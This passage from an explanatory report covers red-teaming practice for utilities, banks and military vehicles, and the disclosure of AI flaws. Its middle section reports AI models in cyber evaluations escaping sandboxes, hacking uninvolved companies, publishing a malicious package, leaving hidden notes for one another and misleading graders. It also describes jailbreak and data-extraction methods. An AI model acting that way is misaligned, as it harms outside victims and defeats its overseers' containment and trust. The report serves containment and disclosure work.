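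The team started without inside knowledge. It sent tailored emails to 13 employees, one of whom ran two malicious files, but a protection the team hadn't known about blocked the files. The team then found outdated software on a web server, along with a small program for running commands on the server from outside. An outside researcher had probably left the program after an earlier, authorised search for flaws. From the server, the team reached a shared drive holding the files of hundreds of users and collected 61 private keys. About two weeks after getting in, the team controlled a server that managed the organisation's Windows accounts.

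A few insiders who knew about the test, called trusted agents, chose the targets and asked the team to try to reach the operational technology (OT) network. The team found no path to it, but got into a database that receives readings from OT devices and feeds the dashboards staff use to make decisions. The team could alter the device data there. It also found a password for an operator's status and alarm screen and opened it, but went no further because time was running out. If a maintenance model had used the database, the team could have given it false readings without entering the OT network.

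Safety precautions made the results harder to interpret. The vulnerability in the web server was so serious that the team reported it immediately instead of waiting until the end. The defenders then hunted for intruders and, over several weeks, removed the team from all but four machines. They did this well, but it is hard to say how much they would have noticed without the warning. Later, the team and the trusted agents agreed that the defenders should keep watching but stop blocking the team, so that the test could continue. In a real attack, the organisation would have had to shut down a server that hundreds of systems depended on.

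A newer CISA advisory compares two organisations that red teams attacked at the same time with nearly identical methods. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a summary by an information-sharing group for water companies, reports that one, a government services organisation, never noticed the attack. Thousands of routine alerts had overwhelmed its staff. The other, a water utility, took at most 20 minutes to cut off each of the three computers that the team had got into by phishing, and later stopped the team from getting into its control network. The red team still eventually took over both organisations' networks and reached cloud accounts.

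WaterISAC attributes the utility's success to defenders who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act fast. This explanation is plausible, though two organisations are too few to rule out others. It is also a reason for the utility to be careful about buying an AI system that raises many false alarms.

### How European banks test live systems

Banks provide an essential service too, but their red teams attack the systems that customers are using. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and requires important financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, which is another name for cyber red-teaming. The European Central Bank (ECB) has a framework for these tests called TIBER-EU. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) describes DORA and its technical rules as law and the framework as detailed guidance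 on following them.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out which firms must test. It covers banks whose failure could threaten the financial system, payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, and the largest insurers and trading venues. It also covers the institutions that clear trades and hold securities. Authorities can exempt a firm whose risks don't justify a test and add other firms whose risks do. Firms must usually test at least once every three years.

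Before the attack, an outside intelligence firm typically spends about four weeks studying the bank and the people likely to attack it. It might find that a criminal gang has been phoning the helpdesks of similar banks, and that a supplier has named this bank's helpdesk software in a press release. The red team turns these findings into a scenario with agreed goals, called flags, such as being able to approve a payment. It then has at least 12 weeks to reach them. The scenario is a much more specific threat model than most AI red teams use.

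If the red team gets stuck, the bank may give it a "leg-up", such as a password, so that one good barrier doesn't leave everything behind it untested. AI testers could do the same. If a team can't fool a bank's fraud model in three weeks, the bank could give it control of the model's output, and the team could spend the remaining time finding out what would get through if the model were fooled.

A small control team inside the bank manages the test without the defenders' knowledge. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), this team can halt the attack at any time if it might damage a system. It checks beforehand that backups work, and during the test it intercepts the defenders' reports before anyone calls the police. The testers may not deliberately interrupt a critical function or destroy equipment without authorisation. They also may not bribe, threaten or blackmail employees.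 Real criminals do, so even a test this realistic leaves out part of the threat. At the end, the testers remove their malware and securely delete the passwords they collected.

A bank can bring its suppliers into the test, whereas the retailer had no right to attack its suppliers. Some of a supplier's staff may join the control team while their colleagues defend the system without knowing about the test. Firms that share a supplier's systems can also be tested together. Each firm assesses its own risks, and one red team attacks them all. A joint test would suit banks that rent the same fraud model, if its developer agreed. The ECB advises keeping the number of parties small, because coordination quickly becomes difficult.

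The test has no pass or fail result. The authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules, which customers could easily mistake for a certificate of security.

The ECB notes that countries could extend TIBER-EU to utilities. A power company could adopt the intelligence work and the secrecy with little change. Live testing would be more dangerous than at a bank because it could injure workers, and an injury can't be reversed the way a damaged database can be restored from a backup. The testing team would have to move to the replica before sending any commands to the controllers.

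### SABER's attacks on autonomous vehicles

DARPA, the US military's research agency, wants to test AI in the field. Researchers have fooled image classifiers for more than a decade, but mostly in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) argues that these results may not show how well the attacks would work in real operations. DARPA plans to address this with a 24-month programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). According to DARPA's *SABER*, the programme aims to build an exemplary AI red team that attacks self-driving ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years.

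The team combines several kinds of attack, which can reveal failures that testing each part alone might miss. For example, a self-driving supply truck might use cameras, GPS and lidar, which measures distances with a laser. If the team sticks a printed pattern on a boulder to make the camera's model mistake it for open ground, the truck still stops because the lidar detects the boulder. But if the team also breaks into the lidar's software and corrupts its data, the truck may hit the boulder. Jamming the GPS, a form of electronic warfare (attacks that use radio and similar signals), could first divert the truck onto the road where the boulder is.

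Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, also says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that "there are more areas of vulnerability than just the model." He lists the surroundings, the sensors, the data pipeline and the communication links.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes on-site exercises that each last at least seven days. The red team's knowledge of the system varies between tests, from full to almost none. Comparing the results should show how much an enemy would gain from stealing the plans. The team also tries to poison training data, with no guarantee that the vehicle's operators will use the poisoned data.

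DARPA measures success by how much the attacks degrade both the vehicle and the decisions of a human on the loop, who supervises the vehicle and can intervene but doesn't approve each step. It also counts the computing power the attackers use, which should help show whether a real enemy could carry out the same attacks.

SABER counts an attack only if it affects the AI. The team may break into the truck's computer, but it has to use that access to make the AI fail. This keeps the research focused, but a real enemy could disable the engine instead. The results will therefore show how vulnerable the truck's AI is, rather than the whole truck. They may also be of little use for understanding chatbots and language-model agents, because the programme deals with small models that classify what sensors detect and excludes generative AI.

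According to SIGNAL Media, the team plans for four months, then runs four exercises on ground vehicles over nine months. It then does the same with drones and writes down the methods that worked. The programme does not include improving the vehicles' defences, but their operators will receive feedback.

Outsiders may learn only part of what the team finds. Participants in the exercises need a security clearance, and DARPA must approve anything they want to publish. There are good reasons to keep ways of crashing a military truck secret, but the secrecy means that a published success rate could cover only some of the tests.

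## What happens when the system being tested can act on its own?

An AI agent might attack outside systems during a test, unlike a power station's controller, which may fail but won't attack anything. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of uninvolved companies during cybersecurity tests.

These tests measured how well the models could attack other systems. The testers gave each model a practice target, often in a capture-the-flag exercise, where the attacker has to find secret information (the flag) on another computer. The developers switched off the safeguards that normally block such work, because the safeguards would have hidden what the models could do. This left the isolation of the test environment as the main protection for everyone outside it.

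### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure whether its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. The research model caused most of the damage. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated environments, without direct internet access.

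The agents still needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these through an internal service, Artifactory. OpenAI trusted this service to supply packages and nothing else. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in it to send their own requests to the internet.

OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents in training runs began using the package service to leave each other notes, starting with a request for a missing file. An internal team noticed some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the service, but the on-call staff advised that it could continue. The agents' activity crashed the service on July 4, and OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator access. It rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents reached the internet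 again the next day.

The AI systems being tested targeted Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets, because it might have the answers to their tasks. They found 14 users' access credentials in a public dataset and uploaded a malicious dataset. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI counted four compromised accounts on four public services in all.

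Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and had reported it to the police by the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. The disclosure describes an attack by autonomous AI agents running on an unknown model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On July 19, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems started the investigation that revealed its connection to the intrusion. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection on July 20, nine days after the first break-in.

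### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 runs of its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the three incidents it found. In September, Anthropic added a fourth, from January, that the first search had missed. Irregular, an outside testing firm, had built the environments for all four. Because the two companies had misunderstood each other about how the environment worked, Anthropic wrongly told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

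| Model | What else went wrong in the test | What the model did | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The command for giving up didn't work | Accidentally cut off its practice target, then broke into an outside machine and collected passwords | The machine's owner, and a person whose details the model read |
| Opus 4.7 | The fictional target shared its name with a real company | Attacked the real company in four separate runs, copied user data and deleted an account | The company and its users |
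| Mythos 5 | The exercise's documents named a Python package that nobody had registered | Published a malicious package under that name on PyPI | The owners of 15 systems that installed it, including a security company whose database the model then entered |
| Internal research model | The practice target shut down after 24 hours, while the model was still working | Scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application | That company |

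Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all cyber evaluations the same day and contacted the three organisations it knew about on July 27. The two it could reach hadn't noticed anything, although the earliest of these break-ins happened in April. Anthropic found the January incident only in August and has since notified everyone affected.

The models reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 acknowledged in its written reasoning that it had reached a real company, but carried on. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that the internet was simulated. The research model stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but when Anthropic replayed the run many times from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

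In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to a fault in the models, but by September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly. For example, when Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run one piece at a time, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had stated this in its reasoning about 1% of the time.

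### Meta, Google and a test with deliberate access

Meta and Google have published less. Meta confirmed on August 5 that Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a flaw in another company's systems during a capture-the-flag test. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving the model internet access. In The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026), Irregular replied that this was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox.

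Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full account after its investigation. Two days after the disclosure, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta to ask when it had detected the attack and when it had told the victim, which Meta had not named.

Google's incidents took place in May, also during a capture-the-flag test by Irregular. Menon (2026) says in *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* that Gemini broke into three companies by guessing passwords and using login details that others had exposed. Kerns (2026) says in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that it reportedly took no data. Google confirmed the break-ins in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them.

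Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. The institute reported this on August 4.

### The test environment as an attack surface

Cyber red teams usually treat their test range as equipment, but when the system under test is a capable agent, the range needs its own threat model, with the agent as the attacker. The range's attack surface includes the package service, any shared passwords, the practice targets and the program that grades the answers.

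OpenAI's agents attacked several of these. One agent replaced a trusted copy of a practice target, stored in the package service, with a version it controlled. If the test had loaded that version, the agent could have completed its task without finding the intended flaw. OpenAI found no evidence that any run used it. Agents also tried to mislead the automated graders about how they had got their answers. A weak test environment can therefore produce wrong results as well as endanger people outside the test.

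Cleaning up is also harder. Testers of European banks have to remove their malware when they finish, but OpenAI's agents left a signing key and some code in the package service. On July 19, agents running on a different model found the key and code and used them to regain administrator access.

Rebuilding the environment doesn't remove what a model has learned. OpenAI trained its research model while agents could leave notes on a package service. After the company rebuilt and restricted the service, agents running on that model left notes in folder names instead.

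### What carries over from cyber practice

People who study computer viruses run them on machines with no connection to anything else, because the software may attack strangers. This practice carries over well to AI agents. OpenAI could have copied the packages its agents needed into the test environment beforehand, instead of letting them use a service that could reach the internet. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection in their tests, so someone should also try to connect to the outside from within the test environment before each run.

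A sealed range can't fully show how an agent would behave on the real internet, a trade-off Anthropic acknowledges. But testers can add realism with copies of real websites, and for a first test of an unreleased model without safeguards, the loss of realism seems well worth accepting.

Emergency contacts work less well because the people who need them don't know about the test. The retailer's staff know which red team to phone if their website goes down, but Hugging Face had nobody to phone. The agents that attacked it were running with their safeguards switched off. When its analysts tried to study the attack with commercial AI models, the equivalent safeguards on those models blocked their requests, so they had to use an open model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines.

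Developers could publish the network addresses they use for tests, with a phone number that someone always answers. This might have helped Hugging Face, whose investigation found the name of OpenAI's package server. It wouldn't always work, because the agents sent many requests through other companies' services.

Stopping conditions carry over, but they have to take effect much faster. A human tester who finds an unexpected connection can phone the client and wait. OpenAI's agents needed less than 13 hours to go from running code on one of Hugging Face's workers to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. After the June 27 alert, OpenAI's staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

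### The model as an insider

In a company's threat model, an insider is someone who already has legitimate access, such as an employee or a contractor. A model under test is in a similar position because it has a working account, tools and time to explore. A defence that only blocks outsiders therefore does not protect against it.

The usual technical precautions against insiders suit models well. Companies give each employee only the access the job requires, record what they do with it, and plant fake passwords that an honest employee would have no reason to use. Contrary to this practice, OpenAI had given many test runs the same credentials for the package service. It is now separating its systems more strictly and adding similar decoys.

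Other parts of an insider-threat programme fit AI models poorly. Companies look for employees with debts or grudges, and rely on the fear of dismissal or prison to deter the rest. Anthropic found no sign that its models had any goal beyond the assigned task, and a model can't be fired or imprisoned. Insiders also usually work alone, whereas OpenAI's agents shared passwords and techniques across separate runs.

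An overzealous contractor may be a better comparison than a spy. A contractor who is told to finish the wiring by Friday but can't find the key to a locked room breaks the lock. The customer can reduce this risk by supplying the key or saying that the job can wait. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI could similarly have reduced the pressure to cheat by removing these tasks or letting agents give up on them.

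### What the rules of engagement must add

A human tester signs the rules of engagement and may face prosecution for ignoring them. A model receives its scope as more text in its prompt, which may or may not affect what it does next. Anthropic measured this by replaying Mythos 5's run from points near its harmful actions, with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the prompt, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

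Opus 4.7 responded more strongly to being told it lacked permission. It acted against the real company's website in about 69% of the unmodified replays. The rate fell to 23% when the website displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the operator told the model it had no permission. All these replays began partway through a run that had already gone wrong, so a model that knew the limits from the start might respect them more often.

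Suppose the retailer replaces its assistant with an agent that can browse the web and write to suppliers, and asks a red team to find out whether it would exceed its authority. The rules of engagement for an ordinary test would still apply, but the team should add several more:

- **Scope.** The prompt names the permitted systems and repeats the list during long runs. The network blocks everything else, so the test stays within its scope even if the agent ignores the prompt.
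- **Invented names.** The team checks that its fictional suppliers don't share a name with real companies. It also registers any package or web address that the exercise mentions, or uses names that nobody outside can register.
- **Giving up.** The agent has a command for abandoning the task, and the team tests it beforehand. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command failed.
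- **Shutting down.** The team stops the agent before it switches off the practice target. Otherwise the agent may go looking for another one, as Anthropic's research model did.
- **Responsibility.** The retailer and the red team agree who checks the isolation, who watches the run and who can stop it without asking anyone.
- **Outsiders.** One named person tells anyone the agent harms, as soon as there is good evidence. The rules also settle who pays for repairs and how the team will protect, return or delete any data the agent took.

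Good evidence supports giving models a command to give up a task. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working version of the command and a promise that using it would carry no penalty. In every replay, the model abandoned the task within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The promise of no penalty may matter as much as the command.

The rule about outsiders can't make it acceptable to attack them, because the retailer can consent only for itself and nobody can get permission in advance from every company an agent might reach.

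### Bad test hygiene or a new kind of target?

There is a strong case that these incidents came from ordinary mistakes in how the tests were set up and run. Those at Anthropic, Meta and Google all involved environments from the same testing firm, and Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Anthropic's models mostly got into other companies' systems by basic methods, such as trying weak passwords. A vulnerability scanner can also reach a stranger's server if someone mistypes an address. At OpenAI, staff let a test continue after linking it to suspicious activity.

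This explains how most of the models reached the internet, but not what they did there. Mythos 5 tried to find money for a phone number so that it could register an email account and publish malware, which a scanner given the wrong address would not do. Poor hygiene also doesn't fully explain the UK incident, because the testers had opened the connection on purpose. OpenAI's case is the hardest to attribute to carelessness alone, because its models found unknown flaws in a service meant to keep them off the internet.

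Blunt Rochester goes further and describes the incidents as a pattern of "malicious behavior". The published evidence doesn't support that, since the models were trying to complete tasks their developers had set, and most of those tasks were to attack something. But her demand for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure doesn't depend on the models being malicious, because a victim has the same repairs to make whatever the model was trying to do.

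The models' behaviour can also improve. In simulated versions of the capture-the-flag incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These simulations were designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models took such actions only when their reasoning correctly identified the environment as fake. The rates therefore don't predict how often the models would attack a real company. They are still far too high for a test team to rely on the model's restraint instead of isolating it.

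## What happens after a flaw is found?

The retailer's red team has found an image file that makes the photograph program contact an internal server, and a chat message that sometimes gets the assistant to pay an undeserved refund. Volunteers maintain the photograph program and an outside developer trained the model, so the retailer can't fix either itself. The usual next step in security is coordinated disclosure, which works well for the image file but badly for the chat message. The finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishes it on an agreed schedule.

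### The image file

If nobody has reported this flaw before, the team sends the file to the volunteers privately and gives them time to respond, commonly 90 days. If they don't reply, the team can contact a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which also helps when one flaw affects many companies' products.

The volunteers open the file and see the request go out, which confirms the report. The flaw then gets an identifier on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, as EchoLeak did. Each entry describes one flaw and the product versions that have it. More than 530 organisations can issue these identifiers, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). A second list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), describes classes of flaws. The image flaw belongs to CWE-918, server-side request forgery, along with thousands of similar mistakes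 in other programs.

Next comes a severity score from 0 to 10, usually under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, the score for a flaw like this one is the sum of two parts. The first reflects how easy the attack is. The attacker can reach the program over the internet (0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77), needs no account (0.85) and doesn't have to trick anyone into helping (0.85):

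8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9

The second part depends on whether the attacker can read data (confidentiality), change it (integrity) or make the system unusable (availability). If the attacker can read everything but do nothing else, this part is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.6. The total is 7.5, which counts as high.

The volunteers release a corrected version and publish the entry at about the same time, so everyone who runs the program can check their version number and update. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that disclosure has led companies to release patches much faster. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have a disclosure process.

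### The chat message

Spring and Householder (2021) of CERT/CC imagined giving CVE identifiers to flaws in machine learning, and followed them through discovery, intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response. The chat message is hard to handle at nearly every stage.

A tester who finds a flaw in a retailer's AI assistant may not know whether to report it to the retailer, which wrote the assistant's instructions, or to the developer, which trained the model. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a report needs to include the model, its version, how the tester accessed it and from which country. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

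The developer then tries the message ten times and gets ten refusals. If the message works 5% of the time, this will happen in about 60% of such checks, so a correct report can easily look wrong. CSET's *Securing AI* recommended that reports of machine learning flaws include working exploits, because defenders find it harder to confirm the flaws without them.

It is also hard to assign an identifier to a flaw. The developer may update a hosted model without showing customers a version number, and if the fraudster rewords the message, it's unclear whether that counts as a second flaw. Sinha and colleagues suggest separate records for a general weakness and for each way of exploiting it, which would mirror CWE and CVE. However, a program could generate thousands of rewordings in an hour, too many to be worth recording separately.

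Flaws in AI products do get CVE entries. Longpre and colleagues count only two related to machine learning, but that count must be out of date, because EchoLeak has an entry. EchoLeak suited the CVE system because it let an outsider steal data from a particular Microsoft product. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) analysed entries from 2021 to 2025 and separated flaws in the AI supply chain from attacks on the AI itself.

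CVSS, a standard severity score for software flaws, is poorly suited to a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text. No data has leaked or changed and the service still works, so the damage part of the score is zero, and the rules then make the whole score zero. This applies even to a chatbot that encourages suicide. Tricking a chatbot into granting an undeserved refund would score above zero, but CVSS has no place for a success rate. Version 3.1 rates the difficulty of an attack as either low or high, and low means the attacker can expect it to work repeatedly. A message that works one time in twenty doesn't meet that definition, even though a fraudster can keep sending it for free until it works.

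Fixing the flaw is the hardest stage. The developer can train the model to refuse the message that exposed it, but the same request may still work if it is reworded, translated or put inside a photograph. Publishing the details helps other companies protect themselves, but it also gives fraudsters an attack with similar versions that nobody has fixed.

A developer that has released a model's weights for anyone to download can't recall them. Old copies of ordinary software also stay in use for years, but their owners usually want the patch, because the flaw puts them at risk. Someone who downloaded a model to jailbreak it has good reason to keep the old version.

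### Repeating the word "poem"

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best-documented cases. It began on July 11, 2023, when researchers found a way to get ChatGPT to output text it had memorised in training. They asked the model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. It repeated the word several hundred times and then produced other text, most of it nonsense, though some matched web pages word for word.

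The researchers extracted 27,171 distinct passages for $200, counting only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words. In a sample of 15,309 model outputs, 9.5% appeared to contain a phone number or email address. The researchers told OpenAI on August 30 and gave it 90 days before publishing. OpenAI blocked the attack.

But the memorised text was still in the weights. The researchers next paid to fine-tune the model through OpenAI's service, using 1,000 examples that taught it to continue text instead of holding a conversation. Afterwards, about 24% of its outputs contained memorised passages. The same method worked about 20% of the time on GPT-4, where the "poem" attack had failed. Nasr and colleagues expect this second attack to be harder to prevent without significant changes to the fine-tuning service.

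After Google released its Gemini models, the researchers tried the first attack on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model drifted off in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35% of the resulting text was memorised, and it came from 23 documents. Sinha and colleagues describe this as Google releasing models with the same vulnerability after OpenAI had patched it, and suggest that better coordination might have prevented it. Their description is accurate, although Gemini leaked far less. Their suggestion is doubtful, because six of the ten researchers who found the flaw worked at Google DeepMind, and coordination is of limited help if the developer doesn't know how to train a model without the flaw.

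### Two older flaws that nobody can remove

Sinha and colleagues point out that security already has flaws like this, and they give two examples.

Researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in modern processors, in January 2018. To save time, these processors guess which instructions a program will need next and start running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in its fast memory. An attacker's program can time its reads from that memory to work out other programs' secrets. Removing the flaw completely would require giving up much of the guessing, which would make processors much slower.

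The internet's networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can deliver traffic to. Its designers assumed these announcements would be true. In 2008, Pakistan's telecom company tried to block YouTube inside the country by announcing a false route, which spread abroad and cut off YouTube for much of the world. Networks can now check signed records of who may announce an address, but the protocol is too entrenched to replace.

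Engineers manage both flaws by patching known attacks where they can, making new ones harder and adding other layers of protection. The retailer does much the same when it limits how much a fooled assistant can pay out. So serious flaws without a complete fix are not new.

The comparison is also weaker because jailbreaks are less well understood. Engineers know why Spectre works, so they can describe which pieces of code are at risk and protect those. BGP's weakness is simple enough to explain in a sentence. Nobody can yet give a similar description of the messages that will jailbreak a particular model, so a developer can't tell how many remain after a fix. A Spectre attack also takes considerable skill, while a patient customer may find a jailbreak by chance.

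Sinha and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that AI has one advantage, in that the world doesn't yet depend on insecure AI designs the way it depends on BGP. That advantage shrinks as more companies connect models to their email and payment systems.

### Bounties and legal protection

A company's bug bounty policy determines which flaws outsiders have a reason to report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, up to August 2025. The researchers found no public way to report a flaw at 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded some common types of AI flaw.

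| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

Companies accept reports of flaws that resemble traditional break-ins or threaten their own property, and often exclude flaws in which the model produces bad text. The pattern is fairly clear, though the numbers are small. Google excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI similarly noted that some problems can't be fixed directly.

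Google's first reason makes sense for a chatbot that only produces text, but not for the retailer's assistant, because the retailer loses money in the fraudster's own session. The retailer should therefore find out before the test whether the developer will accept such a report.

The size of rewards for AI flaws is less of a problem than which flaws the programmes accept. Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes with public prices for AI flaws. Of these, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. Longpre and colleagues report that by January 2026 Google was accepting three of its four categories of prompt attack in its rewards programme and sending reports of forbidden content elsewhere. OpenAI also had separate forms for security flaws and bad content.

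Researchers who report flaws also need protection, since testing a model may break its terms of use. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the policies that mentioned AI included a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. However, a promise from the model's developer doesn't bind the retailer, the courier or a public prosecutor.

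If a tester gets an image generator to produce sexual images of children, keeping the evidence or attaching it to a report may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems give any guidance on this.

### Who should coordinate the reports?

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), also led by Longpre, proposed changes to the whole process. Researchers would submit standard flaw reports and follow agreed rules of engagement. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and include a safe harbour. A shared system would pass each report to every company whose products might have the same flaw.

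In 2026, Longpre and colleagues tried to build that system. They surveyed 12 existing ways to report AI flaws and found that one form had 53 fields and another had seven. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. They saw little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, so a researcher who found a jailbreak that worked on five companies' models had to fill in five different forms.

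Longpre and colleagues' replacement, FLARE-AI, has one form with six required fields. The user first states whether anyone has been harmed, whether a malicious person could use the flaw and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI stops reports that involve such material and directs the user to the proper authorities. For other reports, it produces a machine-readable file and, if the user agrees, sends it to the chosen developers, coordinators and databases. They improved the form after watching security researchers use it, but haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. Sending an unfixed flaw to more people increases the chance of a leak.

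Sinha and colleagues would instead extend the existing cybersecurity bodies, allowing longer deadlines and involving more parties when a flaw has no patch. In practice the two sides have moved closer. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI can send reports to the system CERT/CC already uses for software. Specialists there, including a team for AI incidents, can look for the same flaw in other companies' products, alert those companies and issue CVE identifiers. This seems a good arrangement because it gives AI researchers a form they can understand without requiring a second CERT/CC.

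But the existing bodies are short of capacity. New CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry fully and began to focus on the most dangerous, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026). At a forum that July, the CVE Program (2026) heard that AI tools were finding so many flaws that people were struggling to check the reports and fix the flaws.

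The CVE Program's main response to AI companies so far concerns flaws that their models find in other people's software. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let these companies issue identifiers for such flaws after a human has checked each one. If the software's supplier can't issue its own identifiers, the AI company can publish an entry 72 hours after contacting the supplier, unless someone else has already published one. The six-month pilot doesn't help people report jailbreaks.

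### Retesting the fix

Suppose the developer says it has fixed the flaw that the refund message exposed. The team mainly needs to know whether similar messages still work. Resending the original a few hundred times would show only whether that exact wording does.

Before reporting a flaw, a red team should prepare to test the developer's fix. For example, it could write forty variants of the attack message, including some in other languages and some inside photographs, and measure how often each one works. It would send twenty to the developer and keep the other twenty secret. If the first twenty stop working after the fix but the others succeed as often as before, the developer has blocked the examples without fixing the flaw. If both groups fail, someone who knows how the fix works should spend a few days trying to get around it, since many published defences that stopped old attacks failed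 against new ones.

As with the human reviewer, the team should include some honest requests in the test.

CSET (2025) suggests two further measurements. One is to test the model with and without its safeguards, which would show whether the new filter stopped an attack or the attack would have failed anyway. The other is edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn one text into another. If an attacker could once get a blocked message through by changing three characters and now has to change two hundred, the fix has probably helped. Edit distance is only a rough guide to the attacker's effort, since a person can rewrite a whole message in a minute.

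The team has to repeat its tests when the model changes, and CSET adds that new safeguards or different testers can also change the results. The image file will remain a good test of the photograph program for years, but the secret variants become less useful after the team reports them, because the developer can train on them. The team then has to write new ones.

The retailer can avoid much of this work if the refund tool checks claims itself. The team can then test the tool by sending it a false claim without using the model, and the result is the same every time.

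## What can a red team's result prove?

After three weeks, the retailer's managers have a red-team report and must decide whether to launch the assistant. They may want the report to show that the assistant has a particular flaw, that a certain kind of flaw is rare, or that the assistant is safe enough to use. These claims need very different amounts of support.

A team proves that a flaw exists by demonstrating it. If text hidden in a photograph gets the assistant to pay an £80 refund, and the team can repeat the attack in new conversations, the flaw is real even if the method is odd. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this an "existence proof" and do not object to it.

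To show that such flaws are rare, the team also has to assume that its attempts resemble those of real fraudsters. If 300 attempts all failed, the success rate is probably below 1%, but only for attempts like those 300.

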